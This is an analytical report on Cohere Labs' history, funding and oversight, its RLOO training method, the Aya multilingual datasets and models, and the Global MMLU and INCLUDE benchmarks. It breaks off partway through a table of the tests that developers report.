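# Cohere Labs' influence and track record in multilingual AI and open research

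## The lab, its people and its ties to Cohere

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. The lab is best known for Aya, a series of datasets and models covering dozens of languages, and for a 2025 study that argued that the leading public leaderboard for chatbots favoured large companies.

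A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise or translate. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, though the developer may keep the training data and code private and the licence may forbid some uses. A model trained only on raw text just continues the passage it is given. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what a user asks. Such pairs are plentiful in English and scarce in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, however many people speak them. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

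### From a volunteer group to a company lab

Cohere Labs traces its origins to 2017, when a group of friends, classmates and engineers started For.ai, a loose research collaboration that connected people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Two of For.ai's founding members, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. In June 2022 the company revived the group as Cohere For AI, with a research staff and with Sara Hooker, a research scientist from Google Brain, as its head. The lab took its present name in April 2025.

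The lab's stated aim has hardly changed. In the launch release from Cohere For AI (2022), Hooker wanted to "reimagine how, where, and by whom research is done"; the current motto is about changing where, how and by whom breakthroughs happen. Hooker told VentureBeat that same month that people usually enter machine learning through a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate, typically in places with few openings, and that the lab would create other routes. Asked what success would look like in a year or two, Hooker described a talented engineer from a part of the world with no access joining one of the educational programmes, which is a more modest standard than breakthroughs and easier to check.

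The lab pursues this aim through three programmes. One, the Scholars Program, pairs newcomers with the lab's researchers and gives them computing resources. Another, the open science community, is free to join and has about 4,500 members in 150 countries, according to the lab. People become members by having an application accepted, so the figure is a better measure of the community's reach than of its research. The community has led to some research, though. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Initiative* describes how Abdelrahman Zayed, in Canada, found collaborators in the United States, India and Egypt through the community. The group tested five language models and found that bias in a model's written reasoning steps correlated only weakly with bias in its answers. COLM, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted the paper in 2025.

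The third programme, Catalyst Grants, gives universities, civic bodies and other organisations free use of Cohere's models over the internet. The Cohere Labs page from June 2025 described a narrower scheme that subsidised access for academics who meant to publish a peer-reviewed result. A recent grant went to Lemy, a Toronto nonprofit tool that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services. That work may be worthwhile, but it is quite far from fundamental research. The grant also brings Cohere's products to people who might otherwise have used a competitor's.

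The Scholars Program may be on hold. In November 2026 Cohere Labs' *Scholars Program* page listed applications as closed, and by December 4 the menu on Cohere's website included the community and the grants but no longer the Scholars Program. This could be a gap between intakes. If the programme has ended, the lab has lost the one closest to Hooker's original standard.

Cohere Labs' public list, *Research Papers*, combines work by the lab with work by Cohere's technical staff, so any total taken from it overstates the lab's own output. An entry from September 2026, for example, describes North Small Translate, a translation model that Cohere sells. The lab's themes are easier to identify. Of the nine papers the lab featured in June 2025, six dealt with languages: the language gap in AI safety (two papers), models that handle images as well as text, reasoning across languages, and how to test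 multilingual models (two more). The other three covered the chatbot leaderboard, personalised preferences and coding assistants.

The list for October 2026 has five entries. Three are labelled "multilingual", including AfriGuard, which covers safety and refusals in African languages. The other two concern agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One is about teams of coding agents and the other is about the economics of automating work with agents. Cohere's website now also presents "Future(s) of Work" as a line of research alongside Aya. Five titles from one month are a small sample, but they suggest that the lab has taken up agents and labour economics while continuing its work on languages.

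### RLOO, a result outside languages

One of the lab's results has had influence well beyond multilingual research. After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. The standard algorithm for the last step was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically keeps up to four models in memory at once. One of them, the critic, estimates how good an unfinished answer will turn out to be. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this machinery is unnecessary for a model that already writes competently. Learning did not get worse when they switched off PPO's limit on large updates, which had been active less than 5% of the time. A much older and simpler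 method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset.

Their preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out or RLOO, does without the critic. The model writes $k$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward $R_i$ counts only in so far as it differs from the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 8, 5, 5 and 2. The average reward of the other three answers is 4 for the first answer, 5 for each of the middle two, and 6 for the last. Subtracting these averages gives advantages $A_i$ of +4, 0, 0 and −4. Training pushes the model towards the first answer and away from the last, and the middle two have no effect. The raw rewards are all positive, so using them directly would have reinforced all four answers. Because each answer is left out of its own average, subtracting that average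 reduces the noise in the estimate without biasing it. The method takes more time because the model has to write several answers to every prompt.

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models, added RLOO to its training library within four months. Its *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reported that RLOO used 50–70% less graphics memory than PPO and trained two to three times as fast. At least two more libraries offer it (Dong, *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, 2025; Swift, *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*). Availability in a library is weak evidence of use, but later papers provide stronger evidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used RLOO to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and raised its score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0. Much of that gain came from the preference data, since the same algorithm reached only 69.8 with a different reward model. In 2026 researchers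 applied RLOO to kinds of task that Ahmadian and colleagues had not tried: web search in *Search More, Think Less* (2026), mathematics with tools in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), and programming in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed the rule in 2019, as Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge, and some papers that use it, such as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), build directly on the 2019 paper. The 2024 paper's contribution was to show that such a simple rule is enough for large language models. GRPO, a popular method closely related to RLOO, also divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that this scaling is the only difference between the two methods when answers are simply right or wrong and updates are small.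 *Search More, Think Less* uses RLOO because it avoids the bias that the scaling introduces.

### Where people went

*Back to Basics* has eight authors, of whom five gave the lab as their affiliation and three gave Cohere itself. Of the five, Hooker has left, Marzieh Fadaee now runs the lab, and Julia Kreutzer was still mentoring for Cohere in July 2026.

The most important departure was Hooker's. It became public in August 2025, and Hooker stayed through September to oversee that year's Scholars applications. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* that Hooker and Sudip Roy announced their San Francisco company in October. Roy came from the commercial side of Cohere, where he was senior director of inference, the work of running trained models. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, put Adaption Labs' seed round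 at $50 million, led by Emergence Capital Partners. The company aims to build models that keep adapting to their users without expensive retraining. At the lab, Hooker had argued that small, well-trained models can match much larger ones, and Adaption Labs is a commercial bet on a similar idea.

Fadaee was promoted from within Cohere to succeed Hooker. After a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam and a post as research lead at the Dutch startup Zeta Alpha, Fadaee joined Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023 and became a staff research scientist in January 2025, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. When Fadaee took over the lab after more than two years of working under Hooker, Cohere was also replacing its chief technology officer and losing its president.

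There was also continuity below the leadership. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) names thirteen Cohere mentors on that summer's community projects. They include Kreutzer, Daniel D'souza, Viraat Aryabumi and Saurabh Dash, who all co-authored Aya papers. The others are Nikolas Gritsch, Charlie Chen, Nikita Moghe, Irem Ergun, Ali Edalati, David Rau, Ammar Khairi, Tom Sherborne and Tom Hosking. Researchers missing from the list may still have been at Cohere, since not every researcher mentors.

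The lab was set up to produce careers like Ergun's. Ergun joined the open science community as an outsider about four years ago, was mentoring others by 2026, and now works on reinforcement learning at Cohere. Cohere gives similar accounts of Ram Kadiyala and Jebish Purbey, who joined the community looking for direction and were leading international collaborations within two years.

But these are the people a company picks for its blog, and any lab looks good if judged only by its prominent alumni. A programme that selects talented applicants will also have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing. A fair count would follow every Scholar from a given year, including those who left research, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. These careers show that the lab can help an outsider into research, but without such a count it is unknown how often it does.

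### Money, legal status and oversight

Journalists regularly call the lab a nonprofit. Fortune (2025) did so in March 2025, and BetaKit referred to Cohere's "non-profit research division" that September. This was reasonable, because the lab used the word itself, from its 2022 launch release to its website in June 2025. It has since dropped the word, and its Hugging Face profile now describes it as "Cohere's research lab", in a sentence otherwise nearly identical to the one on the 2025 website.

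"Non-profit" can mean only that the lab does not try to make money, which nobody disputes, or that it is a separate legal body with its own board and accounts and a duty to its mission. The claims made in 2022 leaned towards the second meaning. Hooker said in TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022) that Cohere For AI was "structured as a nonprofit", with "a distinct separation" from the company to protect its independence. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, a partner page, goes further and describes the lab as a "registered non-profit".

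No registry entry or tax filing for such a body has come to light, and none of these descriptions gives a registration number, a jurisdiction or a director's name. Other evidence suggests that the lab is a department of Cohere. *Back to Basics* lists Cohere email addresses for all eight authors, from both the lab and the company. Hooker was a vice president of research at Cohere while heading the lab. The lab's announcements appear on Cohere's research blog alongside product launches. None of this rules out a separate entity that shares staff and services with its parent, and one may have existed and lapsed. But a separate legal existence remains unproven, so "company research lab" is the safer description.

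Cohere funds the lab, as Hooker said from the start. Cohere's own money comes mainly from investors, who had put in about $1.5 billion by September 2025, according to BetaKit. The Canadian government has also committed $240 million to the company for computing power. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record lists the recipient as Cohere Inc., a for-profit organisation, and part of the sum may have to be repaid. This contribution should not be counted as public funding for the lab.

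Who controls the lab became clearer in August 2025, when Cohere hired Joelle Pineau, formerly head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, as its first chief AI officer. Pineau "plays a key role in the company's product strategy and oversees Cohere Labs", according to HumanX's conference biography, *Joelle Pineau*. The same executive is therefore responsible for both Cohere's products and the lab's research. *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau* reports that, on arrival, Pineau wanted to focus more of Cohere's research on North, the company's platform for businesses, and to work on secure agents and benchmarks for them. The remark concerned Cohere's research in general, and there is no public case of Pineau stopping or redirecting a project at the lab. Still, this reporting line is hard to reconcile with the "distinct separation" of 2022.

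Over the same period Cohere reorganised its business around "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a government or firm can run under its own control and its own country's laws. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The deal still needs regulatory approval. Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, more than 1,000 employees, and a research centre at Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office. Pineau has spoken for the company on the politics of these changes. In April, when talk of a merger had come up at a parliamentary committee, she promised that Cohere would always keep its headquarters in Canada.

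Nothing in the record shows that any of this has changed what the lab does. The lab's recent papers on agents fit what Pineau said in 2025, but most of the industry turned to agents in those years, and a lab with no commercial parent might well have done the same. The Aleph Alpha agreement is too recent to have shaped papers that came out in October. Sovereign AI does overlap with the lab's older subject, multilingual AI, in one project. In May 2026 Cohere and the Montreal institute Mila announced a plan to study how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, beginning with Quebec French, and Mila (2026) presented it as support for adoption by businesses and the public sector. Governments that buy sovereign AI want it to work in their own languages, so the company's strategy may well protect multilingual research. The languages most at risk of neglect would then be those without a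 government or a large firm behind them.

There is also a good case for a lab inside a company. Training language models takes hardware and engineers that few universities or charities can afford, and three of the eight authors on *Back to Basics* came from Cohere's commercial side. A nonprofit also has to depend on somebody, and its legal status doesn't guarantee its independence. When the lab launched in 2022, TechCrunch's reporter pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and then took a billion dollars from Microsoft as a "capped-profit" company. A lab's conduct is probably better evidence than its legal status, and this lab has a good record on publication. Cohere let its researchers publish RLOO, which would have been worth something as a trade secret, and so make it available to every competitor. But there is no prominent case of the lab publishing something that Cohere had reason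 to want buried. The leaderboard study doesn't count, because its complaint suited Cohere as one of the smaller companies on the leaderboard.

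## The Aya datasets and models: what was built, who uses them and how well they serve small languages

Aya is the lab's largest project and the one that relied most on its community of volunteers. It started from a shortage of training data in languages other than English. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which 73% of popular instruction-tuning datasets were mainly in English. Developers could translate English examples by machine, but few had asked speakers of other languages to write their own.

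### What the volunteers wrote

The lab built a website where anyone could register, choose a language and then write new prompt-and-answer pairs, correct existing ones or rate other people's. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that this produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch and corrected 21,629 from older datasets. The other 43,641 are corrected versions of the volunteers' original pairs, so the total includes many near-duplicates.

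Singh and colleagues report participants from 119 countries and Üstün and colleagues report 110, both for the same 2,997 people. The higher figure is better because it comes from the paper on the data collection and is based on the country of residence that people entered when they registered. But not everyone who registered contributed to the finished dataset. It has an average of 24.75 annotators per language, which across 65 languages makes about 1,600 people at most, and fewer if some worked in several languages.

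Contributions were also spread very unevenly. Malagasy has 14,597 prompt-and-answer pairs, while Kurdish has 79. In twelve languages the five most active contributors supplied all the pairs, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did, so a model that learns Zulu from this dataset learns one person's writing habits. One prolific contributor misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 items in which the prompt was an extract of text with no instruction and the answer was its continuation.

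Even so, about 81% of the volunteers' votes on the original pairs were favourable, compared with 50% for xP3, an older multilingual dataset built from templates. The voters were contributors themselves, so this is only moderate evidence of quality.

### From 204,000 examples to 513 million

The much larger Aya Collection adapts existing datasets in two ways. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turn an ordinary dataset into instructions. For example, a template might place "Summarise this article" before a news story and use the story's existing summary as the answer. The team applied templates to 44 datasets and translated 19 datasets with NLLB, a machine translation model from Meta. The result was 513 million examples in 114 languages. That language count seems to include dialects, since Singh and colleagues describe the translated part as 101 languages and 114 dialects. The human-written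 dataset is about 0.04% of the collection's size.

Translation quality varied widely. On chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, NLLB's translations out of English averaged 48 and ranged from 10.9 to 69.6. The team inspected the output and discarded two varieties with badly wrong translations. Some errors make a question meaningless. For the lab's test set, NLLB translated "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary" into Spanish with the words for "discouraged" and "tired", so neither option named a fish.

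A more serious objection is that even a perfectly translated English question is one that an English speaker thought of. Telugu volunteers added all the Sathakams they could find, a genre of poetry taught in schools, and no translated English dataset would have supplied those. The best defence of translation is that many languages otherwise had almost no data. That justifies using translated examples to extend coverage, but the figure of 513 million doesn't measure how much anyone knows about these languages.

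### From Aya 101 to Tiny Aya

The first model, Aya 101, came out with the data in February 2024. The lab trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model from 2020, on a mixture of 203 million examples in 101 languages. Üstün and colleagues compared it mainly with mT0x, another version of mT5 trained on the same languages with older data. They report relative gains of 13.1% on tasks with fixed answers and 11.7% on tasks that require writing. In seven languages, human judges preferred Aya 101's answers 75% of the time. Since both models started from mT5, most of the gain probably came from the new training mixture.

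| Model | Year | Parameters | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 2024 | 13 billion | 101 | Apache 2.0 |
| Aya 23 | 2024 | 8 and 35 billion | 23 | Non-commercial |
| Aya Expanse | 2024 | 8 and 32 billion | 23 | Non-commercial |
| Aya Vision | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | 23 | Non-commercial |
| Tiny Aya | 2026 | 3.35 billion | 70 (67 named) | Non-commercial |

Three months later the lab cut the list to 23 languages with Aya 23, which it presented as an experiment in giving more of the model's capacity to fewer languages. In a model of fixed size, languages compete for the same parameters, so performance per language tends to fall as more are added, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Aya Expanse kept the 23 languages, and Aya Vision added images. The cut helped speakers of languages such as Arabic and Hindi, but it left out most of the low-resource languages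 for which the lab had recruited volunteers.

Tiny Aya, a much smaller model, partly reversed this. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of languages as 70, but its own table and Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* both name 67. Of these, 31 are in the European group and ten in the African one, and none is indigenous to the Americas. The model covers Wolof, which Aya 101 had to leave out because mT5 had not been trained on it, but not Sinhala, Kurdish or Nyanja, which Aya 101 covered.

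The lab tried to make room for more languages at several stages. The first was the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer built mostly from English breaks Khmer or Amharic into many tiny fragments, which makes the model slower and leaves less room for text. The lab therefore weighted each language $i$ in the tokenizer's data as follows:

$$w_i = \frac{w_i^d \, w_i^b}{\sum_n w_n^d \, w_n^b}$$

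Here $w_i^d$ reflects how much data the language has, and $w_i^b$ is a weight for its bucket, the group of languages that share its family and script. Suppose two languages have data weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and bucket weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The products are 0.225 and 0.075, so the share of the language with less data rises from 10% to 25%.

Instruction tuning then relied heavily on other models rather than on asking speakers of each language to write examples. Cohere's translation model or DeepSeek-V3 translated examples into languages that lacked them. For some prompts, a model rewrote the translation to sound more natural or to use local references, which the lab did to address the complaint that translated prompts remain English in style and subject. For some datasets, three large models each wrote an answer and Cohere's Command A combined the best parts.

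Finally, the lab trained versions on regional groups of languages and combined each one's weights with those of a version trained on all the languages. The merged models are Earth (Africa and West Asia), Fire (South Asia) and Water (Asia-Pacific and Europe), alongside the all-purpose Global. The regional models translate from English better than Global does, by an average of 5.5 points for South Asian languages but only 1.7 for African ones.

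In the lab's own results, Tiny Aya Global correctly answered 39.2% of school mathematics problems in African languages, against 17.6% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and 20.9% for Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 4B. Across all 35 languages in the mathematics test, it scored below both. It also trailed Gemma 3 4B on all three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including Global MMLU, but it had the highest average translation score among the general-purpose models.

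The results for open-ended writing are less reliable than the mathematics result. Tiny Aya scored 86.9 out of 100 on one such writing test, against 77.6 for Gemma 3 4B, and its scores varied much less between languages. But the lab translated the test prompts with the same two systems it used for the training data, and another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. For the mathematics test, native speakers had checked the translations.

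Tiny Aya is also small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Compressed to 2.14 gigabytes, it produces about ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second on an iPhone 13. But on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, it tended to do better when the question was in English. The gap was widest in Africa and South Asia, where users would gain most from asking in their own language.

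### Who uses Aya

Citations and downloads are the easiest signs of uptake to count, but the least informative. A paper can cite Aya in a list of multilingual projects without using it. Hugging Face's download count can rise because a script repeatedly fetches the same file, and it doesn't show whether the user is a hospital or a student. Building something with a model or dataset is stronger evidence of uptake because it takes more effort.

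The most visible group of derived projects comes from Expedition Tiny Aya, a programme the lab ran soon after the model's release. Cohere describes thirteen projects. One team built an offline voice assistant for children, and another built an Android system that turns requests in dozens of languages into commands for other software. A third connected Tiny Aya to existing image models, keeping most of the parameters fixed to save computing power.

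Some of the research was more useful to outsiders than a demonstration. One team found that safety tests give markedly different results when prompts mix languages, as many bilingual people do in conversation. Another taught Tiny Aya to write its mathematics as ideas, lemmas and sketches, but found that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

All thirteen teams had a mentor from Cohere, so their work shows that people with modest hardware can build on Tiny Aya when its makers help. It is unclear how many teams would have chosen the model without the programme.

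The lab also reuses its own work. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained Tiny Aya to reason in the language of the question, whereas most models switch to English. Their data included the Aya Collection, released two years earlier. The new model reasoned in the right language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, although its training data had examples of such reasoning in only 45. Adding languages improved performance in the others, so the curse of multilinguality did not seem to apply to this skill. This is a good sign for the lab's research programme, but not evidence of outside demand.

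The strongest kind of uptake is when another developer trains its own model on the data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, did this in 2024 with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for instruction tuning. About 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 examples in its training mixture came from the Aya Dataset, although the institute could have used any open data. Anyone who trains on the Tülu 3 mixture also uses the Aya volunteers' work.

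One recipe from 2024 doesn't show that developers still choose Aya in 2026, or that the Aya examples improved Tülu 3. It is also hard to know how common this kind of use is, because most large companies don't publish lists of their training data. Still, the clearest case involves the small human-written dataset rather than the huge translated collection.

### An independent test of grammar

Researchers at the University of Groningen have tested Tiny Aya without Cohere Labs' involvement. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used MultiBLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word form. One English pair is "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

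Chen and Jumelet sorted the 101 languages by how much text each has on the web. Tiny Aya's base model, the version before instruction tuning, scored 97.6% on the seven languages with the most text and 62.1% on the 36 with the least. They conclude that, despite claims of more equal support, the model "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages".

The numbers are sound, but the bottom group is a poor test of that claim. It includes Gothic, Hittite, Phrygian and other languages that no chatbot user speaks, and some have very few sentence pairs (Tupinambá has nine). Of its 36 languages, only Wolof is on Tiny Aya's list. Every other model in the study showed a similar decline. Gemma 3 27B, which is about eight times the size of Tiny Aya, fell from 98.6% to 66.7%.

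A fairer comparison uses the 41 tested languages that Cohere Labs says Tiny Aya supports, and models of similar size. The table shows selected results, as the percentage of pairs each base model got right.

| Language | Pairs | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 2,575 | 91.5 | 88.5 | 73.3 |
| Latvian | 3,032 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| Arabic | 1,215 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 90.9 |
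| Finnish | 2,570 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Basque | 273 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| Marathi | 460 | 74.1 | 85.9 | 81.1 |
| Hindi | 1,447 | 67.0 | 98.6 | 97.4 |

Tiny Aya does well in most of the European languages on its list, often slightly better than Gemma 3 4B. Its low Hindi score is startling, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text, so lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. Tiny Aya scored 96.5% in Urdu, which has nearly the same grammar as Hindi but a different script. The problem may therefore be in how the model processes the Devanagari script, which Marathi also uses, or in how the test scores it. Either way, the problem is not visible in the aggregate figures, and the lab ought to investigate it. Chen and Jumelet did not test Fire, the South Asian version.

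Instruction tuning lowered Tiny Aya's average score from 76.7% to 74.6% and its Estonian score from 91.5% to 84.2%. Its scores rose in a few languages, including Welsh (from 85.1% to 90.5%) and Wolof (from 82.3% to 87.2%), while those of the much larger Gemma 3 27B fell to 88.3% in Welsh and 78.0% in Wolof. Tiny Aya lost the least of the six model families on the study's main measure, which adjusts for chance. But when Chen and Jumelet asked it directly which of two sentences was correct, it scored only 54.8%.

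MultiBLiMP also covers only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, so a model can get every Welsh verb ending right and still give a Welsh speaker bad advice. The lab's mathematics test and this grammar test measure very different things. Together they support the limited claim that Tiny Aya is unusually good for its size in several small languages on its list, but has a serious and unexplained weakness in some South Asian ones.

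### Unpaid work and a narrower licence

Volunteers wrote the Aya Dataset without pay. They earned points on a leaderboard, and the organisers sent gifts to committed contributors but could not get any to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Cohere, a company with wealthy investors, gained data and a good reputation from this work. Unpaid work also affects who can take part. More than two-thirds of the registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men.

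Singh and colleagues reply that contributors took part to give their languages a place in a digital economy, not for money. The organiser for Malagasy planned to use the data for voice-to-text apps for people who cannot read. Several volunteers became authors, including Shivalika Singh, the paper's first author. The best reply, though, is that the lab released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Cohere got no exclusive right to what the volunteers gave. Anyone can use it for any purpose, including a competitor or a contributor's own start-up.

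That reply doesn't apply to the later models. Since Aya 23, the lab has released them under a licence that forbids commercial use. The same terms cover the reasoning models of September 2026, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*. To download Tiny Aya's base model, users must give their name, affiliation and country and tick a box promising non-commercial use. Commercial users must contact Cohere's sales team.

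Tiny Aya's licence terms are a poor fit for a model meant to reach neglected languages on cheap devices, because local businesses are the most likely to turn it into something useful there. Cohere is entitled to protect a model that cost a great deal to train, and the terms leave academic researchers free to work, but a firm in Madagascar would need Cohere's permission to sell a product built on the model. The firm can sell a product trained on the 14,597 Malagasy examples that volunteers wrote. It can also sell one built on Qwen 3 4B, which has an Apache licence, but that model solved only about 6% of the mathematics problems in African languages.

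## Tests for models in many languages: Global MMLU and the work around it

Until recently, most developers measured how well a model worked in languages such as Turkish or Swahili by testing it on machine-translated English exam questions. The lab did this too when it tested Aya 101. But like Aya's translated training data, these tests contain garbled text and reflect an English speaker's choice of subjects. The lab's main attempt to correct these faults is a test called Global MMLU.

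### Translating and checking the questions

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an English test from 2020 with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history. Its most widely used multilingual version was a ChatGPT translation into 26 languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) offered a replacement, *Global MMLU*, in 42 languages, including English.

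The Global MMLU team first used Google Translate to translate the test into the 41 languages other than English. Its output was closer to human translations than GPT-3.5's, and using it avoided the bias that language models tend to have towards text they wrote themselves. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers worked on eleven more, including Amharic, Telugu and Ukrainian. Translations for another ten languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, came from MMMLU, a version of MMLU that OpenAI had commissioned from professional translators. The remaining 16 languages, including Greek, Hausa and Somali, had only the machine translation.

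Global MMLU is easy to confuse with MMMLU, an OpenAI test that covers 14 languages and has no cultural labels. A company that reports an MMMLU score isn't using Cohere Labs' work.

*Recovered in Translation* (2026), a paper on translating benchmarks automatically, objects that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text. That figure seems too low for the ten languages from OpenAI's set and too high for the volunteers' languages. Volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language, under 3% of the full test. They may have read and approved others, but most questions in those languages are probably still raw machine translation.

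Machine-translated tests can inflate a model's score. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models learned Yoruba largely from machine translations, so the test resembled their training data. If so, scores on such tests are least reliable in the languages where good translations are hardest to get.

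### Which questions depend on culture

The team also studied how much of MMLU depends on knowing a particular place. About 200 annotators, some paid and some volunteers, reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people reviewing each question. They marked whether answering required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators gave it the same mark, and as culturally neutral (the paper says "agnostic") if no mark got that much support. The team then applied the labels to the same questions in the other languages.

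This produced 792 sensitive questions, or 28% of the sample. The claim in the paper's introduction that 28% of questions require knowledge of Western cultures is overstated, because that figure covers every culture and region. Among the sensitive questions, 86.5% of the cultural tags were Western, and 84.9% of the regional tags were for North America or Europe. The bias is still severe, and it is mostly toward the United States, since 73.9% of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of that country.

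Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on only the neutral questions and on only the sensitive ones. On average, 3.4 models changed places when only the neutral questions counted, and 5.7 did when only the sensitive ones counted. In Greek, one of the more dramatic cases, Cohere's Command R+ rose three places on the sensitive questions and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B fell four, although neither moved on the neutral ones. A Greek company could therefore choose differently between the two models depending on which questions it looked at.

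The sensitive and neutral questions also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't show that Command R+ knows more about culture. Over half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and only 3% from science, technology and mathematics, which supply 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is strong in mathematics will therefore fall in the ranking on the sensitive questions, regardless of how much it knows about culture. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, fell three places on them in French, German and Spanish. Machine translation may also have affected the Greek results, and Greek is not among the ten languages that Command R+ officially supports.

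Some of the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 comes from the sizes of the two groups. Neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to look like the overall ranking. The sensitive group is much smaller, so its rankings would move more even if the labels were random. The paper would have been more convincing if it had compared the sensitive questions with random groups of 792 questions.

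A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, deals with part of the problem. It has 200 culturally sensitive and 200 neutral questions in each of 15 languages, all translated or corrected by people, and it draws both groups mostly from the same subjects. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones in the full test, but lower in Lite, which suggests that the full test's choice of subjects had hidden how difficult the sensitive questions were. Model rankings on Lite still varied more for the sensitive questions.

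Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately. This suits Cohere, because they also note that its Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive questions. There is no sign that anyone chose the labels for that reason, since annotators applied them to the English questions by majority vote.

### Local exams and better habits

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which the lab built with the Swiss university EPFL and others, collects questions from exams that people in each country sit, rather than labelling American questions. It has 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries, including questions from university entrance papers, medical licensing exams and driving tests. About 60% came from new sources and the rest from existing datasets. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got about 77% right on a sample of 22,635.

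INCLUDE avoids translation, but its scores are harder to compare across languages. Global MMLU uses the same questions in every language, so a model that scores lower in Telugu than in French is probably weaker in Telugu, translation errors aside. In INCLUDE, a lower score might only reflect harder Telugu exams. INCLUDE's labels are also coarser, because the team classified whole exams rather than single questions. The two tests are best used together, INCLUDE to compare different models in the same language and Global MMLU to see how one model's performance varies across languages.

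Both are multiple-choice tests, and most people use a chatbot to write. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, turned to tests of writing and argued that researchers were repeating mistakes that the field of machine translation had spent decades fixing. Their recommendations are mostly good statistical hygiene:

- Use prompts written in the target language, or check and document the quality of the translations.
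- Test whether a difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.
- Report each language and task as well as the average.
- Read the outputs and look for patterns in the errors.
- Publish the exact prompts, code, outputs and scores.

One experiment shows why the first point matters. The team took 250 prompts that people had written in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare two models' answers. With the original prompts, the lab's own Aya Expanse 8B beat Google's Gemma 2 9B by a margin of 0.18 in win rate. Its apparent lead nearly doubled, to 0.32, when Aya Expanse 32B did the translating, but grew by only 0.02 with Google Translate. In another comparison, even 300 prompts were too few to show whether Aya Expanse 8B or Qwen2.5 7B was better in Chinese. The lab deserves credit for publishing results that weaken some of its own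 earlier claims.

### Which tests developers report

Kreutzer and colleagues also surveyed the writing tests, but not the multiple-choice tests, that developers reported when they released open models. Translation, school mathematics and news summaries were the most common, and developers rarely tested every language a model supported. The table lists some of the main multilingual tests that developers reported for prominent models in 2025.

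| Developer | Model | Multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|
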